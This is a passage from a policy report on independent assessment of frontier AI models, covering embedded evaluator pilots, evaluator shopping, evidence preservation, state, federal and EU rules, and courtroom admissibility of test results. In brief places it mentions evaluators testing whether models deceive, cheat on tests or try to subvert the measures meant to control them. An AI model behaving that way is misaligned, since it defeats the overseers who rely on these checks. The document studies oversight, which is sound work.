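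METR's arrangement with Anthropic differs in that METR takes no funding from AI companies. Six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October 2026, using company equipment, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

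On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its own pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant any request for further access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

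Transluce says this is not employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He is less sure about Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

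Refusing payment therefore removes only part of the developer's influence, because the evaluator may still want to be invited to the next assessment. Transluce, for example, hopes to do a broader one in early 2027.

### Shopping for a favourable finding

Kalkar and colleagues compare the present arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold securities paid government-designated agencies to rate them. If one agency wouldn't give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could go to another that would. Investors relied on the ratings, and the value of securities that the agencies had rated as very safe collapsed along with the housing market.

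The comparison fits a commercial evaluator that hopes for repeat business better than it fits METR or Transluce. It will also fit better as laws attach duties to findings. Banks wanted top ratings because investors relied on them, and a developer would similarly value a finding that exempts its model from a costly legal duty.

Choosing among testers can distort the result even when every tester is honest. Suppose a law applies to any model that succeeds in at least 30% of attempts at a hacking test. Suppose also that competent bodies' scores for one model follow a normal distribution with a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. About one body in four would report less than 30%. A developer that commissioned five independent tests and published only the lowest score would have about a 76% chance of having a score below the threshold to publish (1 − 0.75⁵).

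Accrediting all five bodies wouldn't prevent this, because none of them did anything wrong. Narrowing the spread between their results would help, and so would requiring developers to register every test before it starts and disclose every result. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins, stating their question, methods and the model version. If a regulator kept those plans, it would notice when a developer had commissioned five tests and published one.

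### Pooled fees, assignment and bans on advice

Kalkar and colleagues also propose that developers no longer choose their evaluators. One public or independent body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers, assign an evaluator to each assessment and pay the evaluator. In the example above, the developer's chance of a score under the threshold would fall back to about one in four.

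Most of the precedents they cite are better support for charging the company than for having someone else choose the tester. American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose the auditors themselves. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but they run their own clinical trials. The closest precedent is in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays.

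The federal clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would also assign auditors to audits and help new firms enter the market. The Federation argues in its memo that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors should do the testing under government oversight. Developers could choose whether to pay the industry fee, so one that expected a bad result could stay out unless the law or its customers gave it a reason to join.

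A federal clearinghouse could also replace the developer's influence with the government's. An administration that wanted a model released quickly, or wanted a foreign model to look dangerous, might pressure whoever assigns the auditors. The reported plan to put senior officials of the American testing institute under the White House makes this a practical concern. Publishing the assignments, or choosing among qualified evaluators by lot, would make such pressure easier to detect.

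Assigning evaluators also requires having enough of them to choose from. Few organisations can test the most capable models, and Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same social circles and hold similar views of AI risk. A lottery among four organisations with the same outlook would protect against favouritism but wouldn't add a different perspective. The fund would therefore also pay for training and give grants to new entrants.

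Another remedy is to ban assessors from selling advice to the firms they assess. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because a lucrative consulting contract can make an auditor reluctant to upset the client. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to developers they evaluate, and would exclude staff if they or their close relatives own shares in the developer.

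A ban written in those terms would not cover much of Accenture's conflict, which comes from buying and reselling Anthropic's products. It might also prohibit useful work, because an evaluator that finds a weakness is often well placed to explain how to fix it. Goodfire's assessments, for example, are meant to help OpenAI fix weaknesses. A sensible rule could let the evaluator explain a fault in its report but leave paid repairs and the testing of those repairs to others.

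Financial independence doesn't guarantee a useful assessment either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Why testers need the developer's help

Developers have a serious argument for working closely with the people who test their models, because someone who uses only the public version can't see most of what matters to a thorough assessment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes how Anthropic gives outside evaluators of hacking ability versions with reduced safeguards so that they can measure capabilities accurately.

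Embedded evaluators can do work that is impossible from outside. Transluce will be able to read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the measures meant to control them, from training to internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

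METR has disagreed with Anthropic even though the company gave it close access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could reach that view partly because Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

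This is a good reason not to treat every embedded evaluator as captured, but it is weaker evidence about evaluators that depend on the developer's fees for income. The developer also doesn't have to choose the evaluator it gives access to. A law could require it to give employee-level access to whichever qualified evaluator a third party assigned. It would still be fair for the developer to check that the people it admitted could keep dangerous models and confidential data secure.

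However, some of what embedded evaluators learn is hard for anyone else to check. A conversation with an engineer or a week spent watching a training run can't be repeated the way a benchmark can. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of METR's placement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### What a second body would need

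An agent's score depends on its whole test set-up, as OpenAI notes in its advice on third-party evaluations. The table lists what the first testing body and the developer should preserve so that someone else can repeat the test.

| What to preserve | What a second body could do with it | Why it may be unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs of every attempt | Mark the attempts again and look for cheating | The developer considers them confidential |
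| The grader, its rubric and its version | Find out whether lenient marking raised the score | The provider has updated the grading model |
| Tasks and test machines | Confirm that the tasks could be solved | The tasks are hazardous, or a website they used has changed |
| Scaffold, prompts and settings | Rerun the test under the same conditions | The evaluator wants to protect its software |
| The budget and how it was counted | Give the model the same resources | The report gives only a headline limit |
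| The checkpoint | Repeat the test, or try better elicitation | The developer has retired the model |

The logs are cheap to keep. A token is roughly four characters of English text, so an attempt that used 50 million tokens would fill about 200 megabytes at most, and much less once repeated text is removed. Ten such attempts at each of 96 tasks would fill under 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A checkpoint with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes about a terabyte. Securing it and maintaining the hardware and software to run it would cost far more than storing it.

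How much a second body needs to check a finding depends on the finding. If an agent took over a simulated network, the log contains every command it sent. The second body could send the same commands to a saved copy of the network and see whether the attack works, without using the model. It would still have to trust that the model wrote the commands without human help, but it wouldn't have to rerun the test until the model happened to succeed again.

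A finding that a model *cannot* take over the network is much harder to check. The logs record how the model failed with one scaffold and one budget, but a critic would need the checkpoint to find out what it would have done with better ones. Developers facing a legal duty will usually prefer a "cannot" finding, which is also the kind outsiders are least able to test once the model is gone.

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 indefinitely. For a closed model, the developer would have to preserve the checkpoint and let a second body use it after public access has ended. A law could require this for as long as someone may challenge the finding. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, and a dispute over one could easily continue after the audited model has been withdrawn.

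### Reasons for secrecy

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. A set of questions about making a pathogen, with the model's best answers, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. Publishing tasks can also make them less reliable for testing later models, which may have been trained on them. The Canadian institute's 2026 paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends withholding hazardous datasets and techniques for getting round safeguards, according to AISI's summary. It still recommends that evaluators clearly state a test's purpose and methods.

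That approach would let a reader judge whether a test was well designed, but not whether the evaluator carried it out correctly. A description of the method would not reveal a parsing error like the one in the Network's 2024 pilot. The institutes found that error by sharing code and logs.

The danger of spoiling a test also passes with time. Once an evaluator has replaced its tasks, it could publish the old ones if they weren't hazardous, because training on them later can't change a score a fixed checkpoint has already received.

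Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy from the public's point of view, but they can conceal more. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent body might therefore have interpreted the evidence differently, and the public cannot check this without seeing it.

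Some redactions are less extensive. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove one reference to a confidential draft, and that the removal did not change METR's conclusions.

Evaluators have made this kind of disclosure a condition of their work. METR may say whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether a finding depended heavily on the hidden material. Apollo Research calls similar rights "meta-transparency". Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

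The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the open letter on embedding evaluators, also has a standard, AEF-1, for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If other evaluators used the same standard, readers could more easily compare how freely each had worked, though they still couldn't check the hidden evidence.

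### Sealed archives and a second cleared laboratory

An evaluator can withhold evidence from the public and still let selected others examine it. It could put its logs, tasks, scaffold and grader into an encrypted archive and publish the archive's hash, a short code computed from the contents. Any later change to the archive would change the hash, so a laboratory that opened it two years later could confirm that nobody had edited it. The hash couldn't prove that the evaluator had included every run, which is another reason to register tests in advance.

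Kalkar and colleagues suggest "data vaults", controlled environments that restrict what visitors can copy or keep. They would also give different readers different versions of a report. The developer and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full report, and people resolving a dispute would see the relevant parts. The public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. A regulator or court would have full access when the developer needed to correct something.

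A second laboratory with suitable security clearance could then repeat a disputed test. Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of other qualified evaluators, chosen by the fund administrator and paid from a protected reserve. Neither the developers who paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto the work. The panel's opinion would be most informative if its members ran the test before seeing the first score and everyone had agreed beforehand how large a difference would count as a disagreement. Computing costs are modest even for long hacking runs, so the reserve could cover a fair number of repetitions.

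Government institutes are natural candidates for this role in tests for hacking and biological weapons risks, because they already handle secret material. But a developer that can refuse to submit a model to an institute can also refuse a second test, so the arrangement must oblige developers to cooperate. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority settle disputes over access. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't gain a favourable finding by withholding data.

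OpenAI's pilot includes a weaker safeguard. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can see whether a redaction changed the meaning of the public report, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. Reading the findings also won't show it whether a repeated test would give the same result.

Someone outside the developer also needs the right to open the archive. In August 2026 a US congressman, Greg Casar, asked Anthropic for the logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that Anthropic had replied two weeks after his request without releasing them. A single member of Congress can't compel a company to hand over its records. An evaluation contract could avoid this impasse by naming who may open the archive, on what grounds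 and for how many years.

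## Which laws now decide who may assess AI models

A contract between a developer and an evaluator binds only the two of them, so general rules about who may assess a model, and whether its developer must allow it, have to come from public authorities. Four American states passed laws on the subject between April and September 2026, and members of Congress have proposed two federal schemes. The European Union is working out how to judge evaluators' qualifications, and the British government published a plan for the assurance market in 2025. Most of these schemes call for audits of a company's procedures, but few require an outsider to measure what a model can do.

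### Auditing procedures and measuring capabilities

Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan to test each new model on a simulated company network, and to add security if the model takes over the network. The developer allows 10 million tokens per attempt, the model fails every time, and a manager approves the result. An auditor reads the records, interviews the staff and correctly reports that the company followed its plan. But no model has finished AISI's similar network, "The Last Ones", with so few tokens, and a testing body that allowed 50 million might find that this model can take over the developer's network.

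A second auditor would probably agree with the first, because both would examine the same records. Their agreement would be good evidence about the company's procedures but almost no evidence about the model's hacking ability.

An audit can include some measurement. The auditor could rerun a sample of the developer's tests, or object to the token limit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and its partner AIUC. The service combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. But a law that requires only an audit doesn't guarantee any of this.

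The distinction also affects which accreditation would be relevant. ISO/IEC 17025 does not cover audits of procedures, so a legislature that wants only audits has little reason to mention it.

### California: designation and registration

California's SB 813 created a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor signed on 9 September. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The text sets this deadline only for the agency's rules, so the first designations could come later. Kalkar and colleagues instead describe the law as requiring organisations to receive their designation by 2028.

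Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, has staff with sufficient technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency itself must decide how much expertise is sufficient.

An IVO may accept payment from the developer at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the developer, which could be hard to judge for Accenture, Anthropic's partner for embedded evaluation. A fixed fee would satisfy the payment rule, but the agency would have to decide whether Accenture's heavy use of Anthropic's programming tool counts as operational dependence.

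SB 813 doesn't mention accreditation or proficiency testing, and it doesn't require IVOs to show that their results agree with anyone else's. The agency could add such conditions, because the listed criteria are a minimum and it must consider standards from national and international bodies. It could, for example, require every IVO to take part in interlaboratory comparisons. When deciding on suspensions, the agency must already consider conduct that calls an IVO's competence into question, and repeated poor results in those comparisons might count as such conduct.

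Each IVO will have to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its standards and methods. The agency could use these reports to compare IVOs' methods, but the reports don't have to contain test results. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. That duty covers only the redacted material, so it wouldn't require an IVO to keep the logs that a second body would need to check a finding.

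It is unclear whether an organisation that only measures capabilities could become an IVO. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts a "covered audit" for a third party. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which a testing laboratory doesn't normally do. However, under another clause, an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register, and skill at assessing a model's risks is central to the definition of an IVO. The agency could reasonably read the law either way, and its choice will determine whether bodies such as METR can be designated for their tests alone.

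Earlier versions of the bill would have given the state more influence over the assessments. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version had the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms, based on their plans for limiting the risks of the models they certified. In a later version, a state commission would have developed standards for how auditors assess AI systems. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version in which a covered audit could also be an assessment against an "advanced safety standard".

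The legislature removed these provisions. The enacted law sets conditions for IVOs but leaves them to propose their own methods, so two IVOs could meet every condition while using tests that give different results.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open an online AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, charge annual fees and let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition notes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the law bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. CIO Dive reported that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards mostly cover conduct, so an honest auditor may still lack the skill to get the best performance out of a model.

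SB 813 states that developers do not have to hire an assessor to audit a model in order to develop or operate it in California.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a pilot in Connecticut

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law doesn't specify an authority to designate auditors. Developers will presumably choose their own and have to defend the choice if the state challenges it.

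Financial independence plausibly rules out shareholdings and other business ties between the auditor and the developer. It probably can't stop the developer from paying the auditor, unless someone else pays for the audit. On that reading, Illinois would have to settle the same question as California about firms like Accenture, and the two states could reach different answers about the same firm.

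The Illinois law also requires developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication for the audits. The Transparency Coalition says third-party auditors' job is to verify safety protocols and legal compliance. An auditor who did only that would check, for example, whether the developer had assessed cyberattack risk as its plan promised, but would not measure the model's hacking ability again, which would be a separate and more expensive task.

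Illinois's audits start in 2028, but California's register of auditors may not open until 2029, so a developer looking for its first Illinois auditor could have very few officially recognised organisations to choose from.

Connecticut's pilot, which Kalkar and colleagues cite as HB 5222 of May 2026, is voluntary and smaller. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. A company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

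The pilot would be a good opportunity to compare assessors, because a few organisations will apply the same standards. The department could ask two of them to assess the same system without seeing each other's findings. Five organisations are far too few to produce a reliable assigned value by consensus, but even a few paired assessments would show whether a common standard is enough to make assessors agree.

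Two other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a voluntary licence from the state's Attorney General, who could revoke it if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Obsolescence is a sensible ground for revocation because a token limit that was adequate two years ago may now prevent a test from measuring much of a model's ability. But the Attorney General's office would need technical advice to recognise an obsolete method.

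### Federal licences and federal testing

The two proposals in Congress would have the federal government license assessors. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months. Assessors licensed by the Department of Commerce would verify that the developers were mitigating catastrophic risks, and CAISI (now called CAISSI) would develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

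The other proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft from June. Its first title covers both CAISI and independent verification. According to Kalkar and colleagues, CAISI would license most IVOs, which would audit developers twice a year. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would make it safer for an IVO to publish a finding that a developer disliked, but would also remove one reason to be careful.

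CAISI would be an unusually well-informed licensing authority because it tests models itself. It could give applicants a checkpoint it had already measured and compare their results with its own. But it would also be judging organisations whose findings might contradict its own. An IVO that got a different result might revise it to protect its licence, and the two bodies would then agree more often without either becoming more accurate. Accreditation bodies in other fields avoid this conflict because ISO/IEC 17011 bars them from offering the services they accredit.

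The federal government already measures models' capabilities, but only with developers' consent. CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This testing is much closer to measurement than anything in the state laws.

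The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether it sets any conditions for testers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes its "four layers of controls and audits". Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and a committee of independent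 board members oversees all of this.

The accord therefore leaves developers to measure capabilities. An outside assessor could do its job by confirming that a company runs its hacking test as planned, without checking whether another body would get the same score.

Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The wording that webindia123 reports supports this criticism, since it calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without further detail. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. A company that hired a consultancy to review its paperwork for a week could claim to have met the same commitment as one that gave a specialist laboratory three months with its models.

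The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it morally binding. It acknowledges that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. If they copied the third layer word for word, they would make outside assessment compulsory without specifying who may do it.

The original accord also had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so some auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check exist.

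### The European Union: outside evaluators test the model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models) to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce the risks. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, also agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. They are excused if a model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough but found no suitable evaluator.

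The second exception makes it hard to decide how strictly to define a qualified evaluator. A strict definition would keep out weak evaluators, but it would also make it easier for a developer to say truthfully that it had found no qualified evaluator. Until there are more good evaluators, a stricter definition could mean that outsiders test fewer models.

The Code also calls for reproducible evaluations, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This amounts to rerunning the first body's test, so an evaluation with far too small a token budget could still be reproducible under the Code.

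The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers and can evaluate models itself, has begun to specify what it expects of evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal that the Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know the relevant field, have the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants liked the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how the Office would score financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October and may still change its views.

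Scores could be more informative than California's designation, because a regulator could give more weight to findings from highly rated evaluators. But the proposed criteria describe an evaluator's background, and an evaluator with impressive staff and no conflicts of interest may still miss what a model can do. If the AI Office included results from proficiency tests, its scores would also reflect each evaluator's past accuracy.

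### Britain's roadmap and Singapore's accreditation

In 2025, Britain planned to develop a market in AI assurance, a broad term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in this market and valued it at about £1.01 billion in 2024. The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government dealt with barriers to AI adoption. These figures are a poor guide to how many organisations could test a frontier model, because they include many other kinds of work and independent assurance firms are a relatively small part of the total.

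The roadmap favoured certifying or registering individual professionals as the first step towards better quality. It set out plans to bring professional and standards bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It expressed more caution about accrediting assurance firms, because accreditation works best once there are settled standards for assessing firms.

Certifying individual testers has some appeal for capability testing, because a tester's skill at elicitation can change the score. But two equally qualified testers could still report very different results if one had a tenth of the other's token budget.

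The government website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The roadmap is therefore evidence of what that government intended, but not that its successor has kept the plan.

Singapore does accredit AI testers, through the AI Verify Foundation's programme, but not for tests of dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

The table compares the schemes that select assessors or require their work.

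| Scheme | Who selects the assessor | What the assessor must show | What the assessor examines | Is assessment compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | Expertise, independence and integrity | Mainly internal controls | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently the developer | Competence and financial independence | The developer's handling of catastrophic risks | Yes, every year from 2028 |
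| Connecticut HB 5222 | A state department approves up to five IVOs | Expertise | AI systems, against state standards | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | The Department of Commerce licenses IVOs | A federal licence | Whether developers mitigate catastrophic risks | Yes, twice a year |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI licenses most IVOs | A federal licence | Catastrophic risks of frontier models | Audits twice a year |
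| White House accord | The developer | Independence, undefined | Whether the company's controls work | No, but six companies have committed to it |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Qualifications and independence | The model itself | For signatories, with exceptions |
| Singapore's tester programme | The AI Verify Foundation | Skill, sound finances and a track record | AI applications | No |

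Kalkar and colleagues compare eight enacted and proposed American schemes and list no requirement in any of them for accreditation, proficiency testing or agreement with other assessors. Such requirements would matter less for audits of procedures than for a law that depended on what a model can do. Anthropic has suggested a draft bill that would depend on this. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If two evaluators disagreed about a model's hacking ability, they could also disagree about whether the government had the power to intervene.

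### Whether to designate assessors before methods are settled

The best argument for designating assessors now is that assessments will go ahead anyway. Six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. If governments wait for better methods, developers will choose their own assessors, with few outside limits on whom they pick.

An authority can also check much about an assessor before there is an agreed hacking test. It can find out who owns the assessor, whether its fee depends on the result, how it protects confidential data and whether it keeps adequate records. It can reject a firm that helped design the controls it would review, which is one of Desai's concerns. Legal recognition would probably also bring evaluators more paid work, which would give new organisations a reason to enter a very small field.

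Supporters often compare AI auditors to financial auditors. Citizen Portal reports that Rob Ellerveld, who leads the Transparency Coalition, told Californian legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and called AB 1405 a good first step. The coalition also argues that auditors have a strong reason to be honest, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts.

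That incentive depends on somebody discovering the auditor's mistake. Enron's collapse exposed its accounts, but if an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can't take over a company network, the error may stay hidden until someone uses the model to do it. Financial auditors also work from detailed accounting standards, which have no equivalent yet for AI capabilities.

This lack of standards is the main reason to wait. At the same hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, and she spoke before the bill's author accepted further amendments. But the problem she described is real. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by researchers at the Center for Democracy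 and Technology, a civil society group, also says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

An authority that can't tell a good method from a bad one will have to rely on credentials, size and reputation. This would favour large consultancies over small technical laboratories, even where the laboratories were better at testing models. The first organisations to win approval could then help shape the rules for everyone else. California's agency, for example, is supposed to consult independent verification organisations (IVOs) as appropriate when it revises its criteria, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies.

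The case for waiting is much stronger for capability testing than for audits of procedures. Auditors already have professional standards for independence and evidence, and an authority can check whether they follow those standards. If a state designated a capability tester before anyone had compared its results with those of other bodies, it would give official status to a method of unknown accuracy.

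California could designate auditors of internal controls separately from testers of model capabilities. It could designate the auditors on evidence it can already check, and limit each tester's designation to the kinds of task on which its results held up in an interlaboratory comparison. The state's agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria, which is enough time to organise at least one such comparison on an open-weight model. If the comparison showed that no method was ready for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, the agency could leave that task out of the first designations.

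## How a test result gains legal force, and how it can be contested

Designation determines which bodies may make findings under a law, but not what happens when two of them disagree. Suppose a law requires extra security for any model that succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at a hacking test. A developer's accredited laboratory reports a success rate of 46 ± 3%, and the developer concludes that it does not have to add the extra security. A government institute tests the same checkpoint and reports 55 ± 3%.

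If each ± is an expanded uncertainty, neither range includes the threshold, because the laboratory's ends at 49% and the institute's begins at 52%. The results also conflict with each other, since E_n is 9 / √(3² + 3²), or about 2.1, and anything above 1 counts as a failure. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference in token budget could plausibly explain it. At the rate in AISI's illustration, about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget, a budget about three times as large would account for the whole gap.

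A court can admit either result as evidence and weigh it. A statute can require that a result be presumed correct until someone disproves it, or a public authority can adopt the result in an official decision. Accreditation adds something different in each case.

### Admissible evidence

In an American federal court, the laboratory and the institute would each send an expert to explain its result. According to Kennedys' *86% fake*, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to admit such testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* lists four factors that judges use from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision: testing, peer review, error rate and acceptance among scientists. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal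 Trials* (2026) includes another, whether standards exist for using the technique.

| Factor | How a hacking test does | What accreditation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A laboratory can try its method on models with known or planted abilities | A duty to validate the method, though assessors may accept easy samples |
| Peer review | Some public benchmarks have had it, but private tasks mostly haven't | Little |
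| Error rate | Usually unknown | Little, without proficiency testing |
| Standards | No agreed standard for testing hacking agents | General requirements for staff, equipment and records |
| Acceptance | Many bodies use simulated networks, with different budgets | Evidence that assessors accept the laboratory, not that the field accepts the method |

The biggest gap is the error rate, which is how often the laboratory reports a score below 50% for a model that can do better. A court would want to know this as well as the laboratory's ± 3, which describes only how far the score might move if the laboratory made more attempts at the same tasks. Nobody can calculate the error rate from a single test, so an organiser would have to measure it over many models whose abilities were already known.

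A judge could also admit a test score but exclude the conclusion an expert draws from it. Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026) recounts that in *Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an expert can't connect data to a conclusion merely by asserting the connection. For example, an expert might present data showing that the model took over a simulated network in 46% of attempts, then conclude that it couldn't break into a bank. Accreditation for the network test wouldn't support that conclusion.

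Software that interprets DNA mixtures has passed the *Daubert* test in several American courts. Morvillo Abramowitz reports that judges found it reliable where people could compare its output with other programs' and calculate error rates, and where earlier courts had admitted it. The role of comparison is encouraging for AI evaluators, because comparing results between testing bodies provides the same kind of evidence. Earlier admission is much weaker support. If one judge admits an unvalidated hacking test because nobody objects, later judges may admit it because the first one did.

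Recent legal scholarship on AI evidence mostly deals with material that AI systems produce, but some of it also applies to tests of the systems. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examines watermark detection, which looks for a hidden signal showing that a language model wrote a text. It turns the *Daubert* factors and NIST's digital forensics guidance into a 60-point scale with three mandatory gates, and concludes that the watermarks it tested fell short. Someone could build a similar scale for capability tests. If one gate required a measured error rate, few of today's hacking tests would be likely to pass.

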